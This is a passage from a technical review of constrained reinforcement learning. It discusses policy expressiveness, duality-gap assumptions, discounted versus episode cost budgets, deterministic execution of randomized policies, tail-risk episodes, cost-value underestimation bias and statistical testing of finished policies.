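Networks that control robots often output the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Paternain and colleagues concede that such networks need not be universal. A Gaussian has one peak, whereas an optimal policy may have to randomize between two separate actions. Suppose the machine's speed can vary continuously and medium speeds damage it. A Gaussian centred between slow and fast mostly selects damaging speeds, and one centred on either speed almost never selects the other. If the optimal policy is split evenly between two narrow, distant peaks, no Gaussian gets closer to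 it than about ε = 1, out of a maximum of 2, however large the network is.

Randomization may matter less when the state varies continuously. By the Feinberg–Piunovskiy theorem, for any randomized policy in an atomless model, some deterministic policy achieves the same reward and costs. But that deterministic policy may have to divide the states very finely, and a network may be unable to represent or learn such a division.

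A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and its action distribution can have several peaks. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), such a policy achieved higher reward and lower cost than a Gaussian policy under the same expected-cost formulation. The two policies also had different training algorithms, so the shape of the distribution may not explain the whole difference.

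Recent guarantees still depend on the policy class. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) extends the duality result to risk measures but assumes ε-universality. Saxena and Aggarwal do not assume that the class contains an optimal policy, but their guarantee includes a class-dependent error that further training cannot remove.

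### Finding a good policy in the class

Paternain and colleagues assume in their convergence theorem that, for every multiplier, training returns a policy whose Lagrangian is within δ of the highest value in the class. Dual descent then reaches a multiplier at which the dual function exceeds the constrained optimum by at most the sum of δ, a term proportional to the step size, and any small error the user allows.

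The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the size of δ. Suppose the machine's learner explores too little and always returns the always-slow policy. That policy leaves the budget unused, so the multiplier stays at 0. At that multiplier, the Lagrangian is 1.00 for always slow and 1.379 for always fast, so δ is 0.379. The theorem still holds, but the operator earns 1.00 instead of 1.22. For a large network, one usually cannot measure δ without knowing the highest value of the Lagrangian, which is itself usually unknown. The same δ must also hold for arbitrarily large multipliers, which magnify the effect of any mistake about costs.

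In the earlier two-bridge experiment, exact maximization made δ zero, so the duality gap vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the theorem implies only that the gap comes close to zero.

Paternain and colleagues then grouped states and required the agent to use the same action probabilities throughout each group. Coarser groupings led to larger gaps, and with very coarse ones the agent could not learn a successful policy. These results fit the theory, but they do not show how large ε or δ is for a neural network, because the policy was a table of action probabilities.

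*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* replaces the assumption about the algorithm with one about the problem, called gradient domination. This condition requires the Lagrangian's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters to be large enough wherever the Lagrangian is far below its maximum. Gradient steps then cannot stall at a poor policy, apart from an error that the condition allows. Under this and some smoothness assumptions, the last policy converges to the best one in the class at a rate that does not depend on the number of states or actions. When the algorithm estimates gradients from samples, halving the error takes roughly 16 to 64 times as many samples, depending on the strength of the condition. The paper assumes gradient domination for every multiplier and does not derive it for deep networks.

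### Episode budgets and discounted costs

Safety-Gymnasium usually keeps Safety Gym's budget of 25 for the undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the implementations they tested train their value functions on discounted costs. Their own method uses a discount factor of 0.99.

The discounted total depends heavily on when the costs occur:

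| How an episode cost of 25 arises | Discounted cost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 per step for the first 25 steps | 22.2 |
| 0.025 at every step | 2.5 |
| 1 per step for the last 25 steps | 0.001 |

A limit of 2.5 on the discounted cost allows only two unsafe steps if they come at the start, but 633 if they come at the end.

Converting between the two kinds of budget therefore requires an assumption about timing. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* converts an episode budget d to a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ). For d = 25 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.25. A policy that incurred that cost at every step would have an episode cost of 250. The paper still evaluates each method against the benchmark's original limit.

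An algorithm can partly correct the mismatch by updating its multiplier from actual episode costs, so that the multiplier rises as long as the average exceeds 25. But the policy still learns from discounted values, in which a cost 200 steps ahead counts 13% as much as an immediate one. A higher multiplier increases the weight of all costs by the same factor, so it does not restore the relative weight of delayed ones.

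*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost. Because the two discount factors differ, the best policy may depend on the time step. A network cannot represent a policy that depends on time unless it receives the time as an input, directly or through the state.

### Running a randomized policy without its randomness

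Researchers often train a randomized policy and then run it with its mean or most likely action. For the machine, the optimal probability of running fast is 0.488 at a budget of 0.18 and 0.521 at 0.19. Always taking the likelier action would therefore mean running slow at 0.18 but fast at 0.19, where the cost of 0.310 exceeds the budget by 63%.

Switching off a policy's noise can have a much smaller effect when actions are continuous and the noise is small. *Learning Deterministic Policies* considers a policy that adds independent noise at each step, with a standard deviation of at most σ in each of d action coordinates. If expected totals change by at most L times the change in the actions, switching off the noise changes the reward and each cost by at most Lσ√d, and the Lagrangian by at most (1 + ‖λ‖)Lσ√d. L can grow with episode length, and a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of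 a hazard may violate the assumption.

*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated hybrid truck whose battery must end each trip between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. The constraint applies to the final state instead of a running cost, but it raises the same question about switching off the noise.

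The baseline, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, met the limit in 99.9% of randomized runs late in training. In deterministic runs with 32 different weightings of fuel use, wear and emissions, an average of only 5.1 of the 32 solutions met the limit on a route outside the training set. The unfamiliar route may explain part of this failure, but two of the ten trained policies also missed the limit in deterministic runs on a highway route from the training set. They missed it with 26 and 30 of the 32 weightings, by 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points, although randomized runs on the same route had met it more than 99.7% of the time. The other eight policies met the limit with at least 30 weightings on average.

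Rownak and colleagues also prove that the deterministic run misses the limit by at most the average miss of the randomized runs plus

½ · K · (total variance of the actions),

where K bounds the curvature of the final state as a function of the actions. If the final state is linear in the actions, the noise averages out and the extra term is zero. If it is the square of a single action with mean 0 and variance 0.01, then K = 2. The noise raises the average final state by 0.01, exactly the extra term.

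A multiplier that responds only to randomized runs decays toward zero while those runs succeed, even if the deterministic policy fails. Rownak and colleagues therefore keep the multiplier above a positive minimum. Their full method, which also changes how the policy learns, met the limit with 26.7 of 32 weightings on the unfamiliar route.

### Costly episodes behind an acceptable average

A policy can keep its expected cost within budget and still have runs with very high cost. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 95% of runs and a cost of L in the other 5%. With a budget of 25, L can be as high as 500, which means an unsafe event in half the steps of a 1,000-step episode.

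Tetteh and Fleming measured how often this matters. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and calculated the average cost of the ten worst episodes. The table shows results for one navigation task with a budget of 25. SAC and FOCOPS are two more training algorithms.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
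| TRPO with a multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Four of the five methods exceed the budget even on average, so the limitations of an expected-cost constraint don't fully explain their failure. CPO meets the average limit, but the worst tenth of its episodes accounts for 13.9 of its average cost of 19, and the other episodes average less than 6. Across three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming ran every policy with its mean action, and removing the randomness in this way may have contributed to these figures.

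Stricter constraints did not solve the problem on this task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state and one with a multiplier that responds to the worst episodes. Reward fell almost to zero, and the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost above about 130. But for simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods kept the cost of the worst tenth within 25 without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes are controllable when a policy can often be both safe and successful. However, methods succeeded only on running tasks, and all the complete failures were on navigation tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

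A limit on the worst episodes is not linear in the occupancy measure. Lee and colleagues preserve duality by limiting the cost of individual steps instead, averaged over the costliest fraction β of discounted time. For a suitable threshold t, this average equals the expected value of t + max { 0, c − t }/β, where c is the cost of a step. Once t is fixed, this is an ordinary expected cost.

For the machine, this constraint is equivalent to a budget on average cost. Each step costs 0 or 1, so if a share C of steps is costly and C is at most β, the costliest share β of steps has an average cost of C/β. With β = 0.5, limiting that average to 0.36 is the same as setting a budget of 0.18. The same applies to any benchmark task whose only cost is 1 for each unsafe step, however unevenly the unsafe steps are spread across episodes.

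### Errors in the learned cost values

The theory assumes that expected costs are known, but a network learns them from samples. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost values learned by CPO and a primal-dual method with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The learned values were consistently too low during training in every environment they report.

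Random errors can cause such a bias because the algorithm favours actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three quarters of the time and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. The estimated value of each state is also used to estimate the values of the states before it, so the bias accumulates. At γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.01 at every step adds up to about 1.

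If the machine's learner underestimates every cost by 20% and compares these estimates with the budget, it settles at a true cost of 0.225 instead of 0.18. A multiplier that responds to measured costs would correct this error by rising from 1.22 to 1.53. But it cannot correct errors that differ between states, because a higher multiplier makes the agent too cautious where the estimates are accurate and may still leave it not cautious enough where they are much too low.

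Gao and colleagues counter the bias by adding an extra cost in states that resemble recently visited unsafe ones, and they reduce it when the estimates become too high. Across eight tasks, with six training runs each, their method reduced violations while earning similar reward, and the estimation error moved close to zero. This supports their explanation, but the extra cost also directly discourages the agent from approaching hazards, which could explain some of the reduction. Adding a constant of 5 to the estimates led to more frequent violations than adding 3, so raising the estimates is not enough by itself.

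The method's guarantees do not carry over to neural networks in a useful form. The proof that its cost values converge requires finitely many states, a table of values and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. The bound on how far the policy can exceed the budget after an update contains the same term as CPO's, with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² for total costs. With γ = 0.99, a trust region of 0.01 and a largest cost advantage of 0.1, this term is about 140, compared with a budget of 25.

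In finite models, one can compensate for sampling error by tightening the budget slightly, as Wei and colleagues do for long-run averages. With discounting and the same kind of simulator, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) prove in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* that order 1/ε² samples are enough to find a policy that meets every expected budget and earns within ε of the best reward. They calculate how much to tighten the budget from the model's size and the number of samples. A network's error also depends on how well it generalizes to states it has rarely seen, which their proof does not cover.

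### Testing the finished policy

A test of the finished policy can give a guarantee that does not depend on the policy class, the training algorithm or the learned cost values. If each step costs at most 1, an episode of 1,000 steps costs between 0 and 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true expected cost of the policy exceeds its average over n independent test episodes by at most

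1,000 · √(ln 20 / (2n)).

For 100 episodes this margin is 122, about five times the budget of 25. Reducing it to 5 takes almost 60,000 episodes. Methods that use the observed variance can need far fewer episodes, but rare, very costly ones make the variance large. The test has to run the policy exactly as it will operate, with or without its randomness, and in the same range of situations. The result covers only expected cost, so a limit on the worst episodes needs a separate test.
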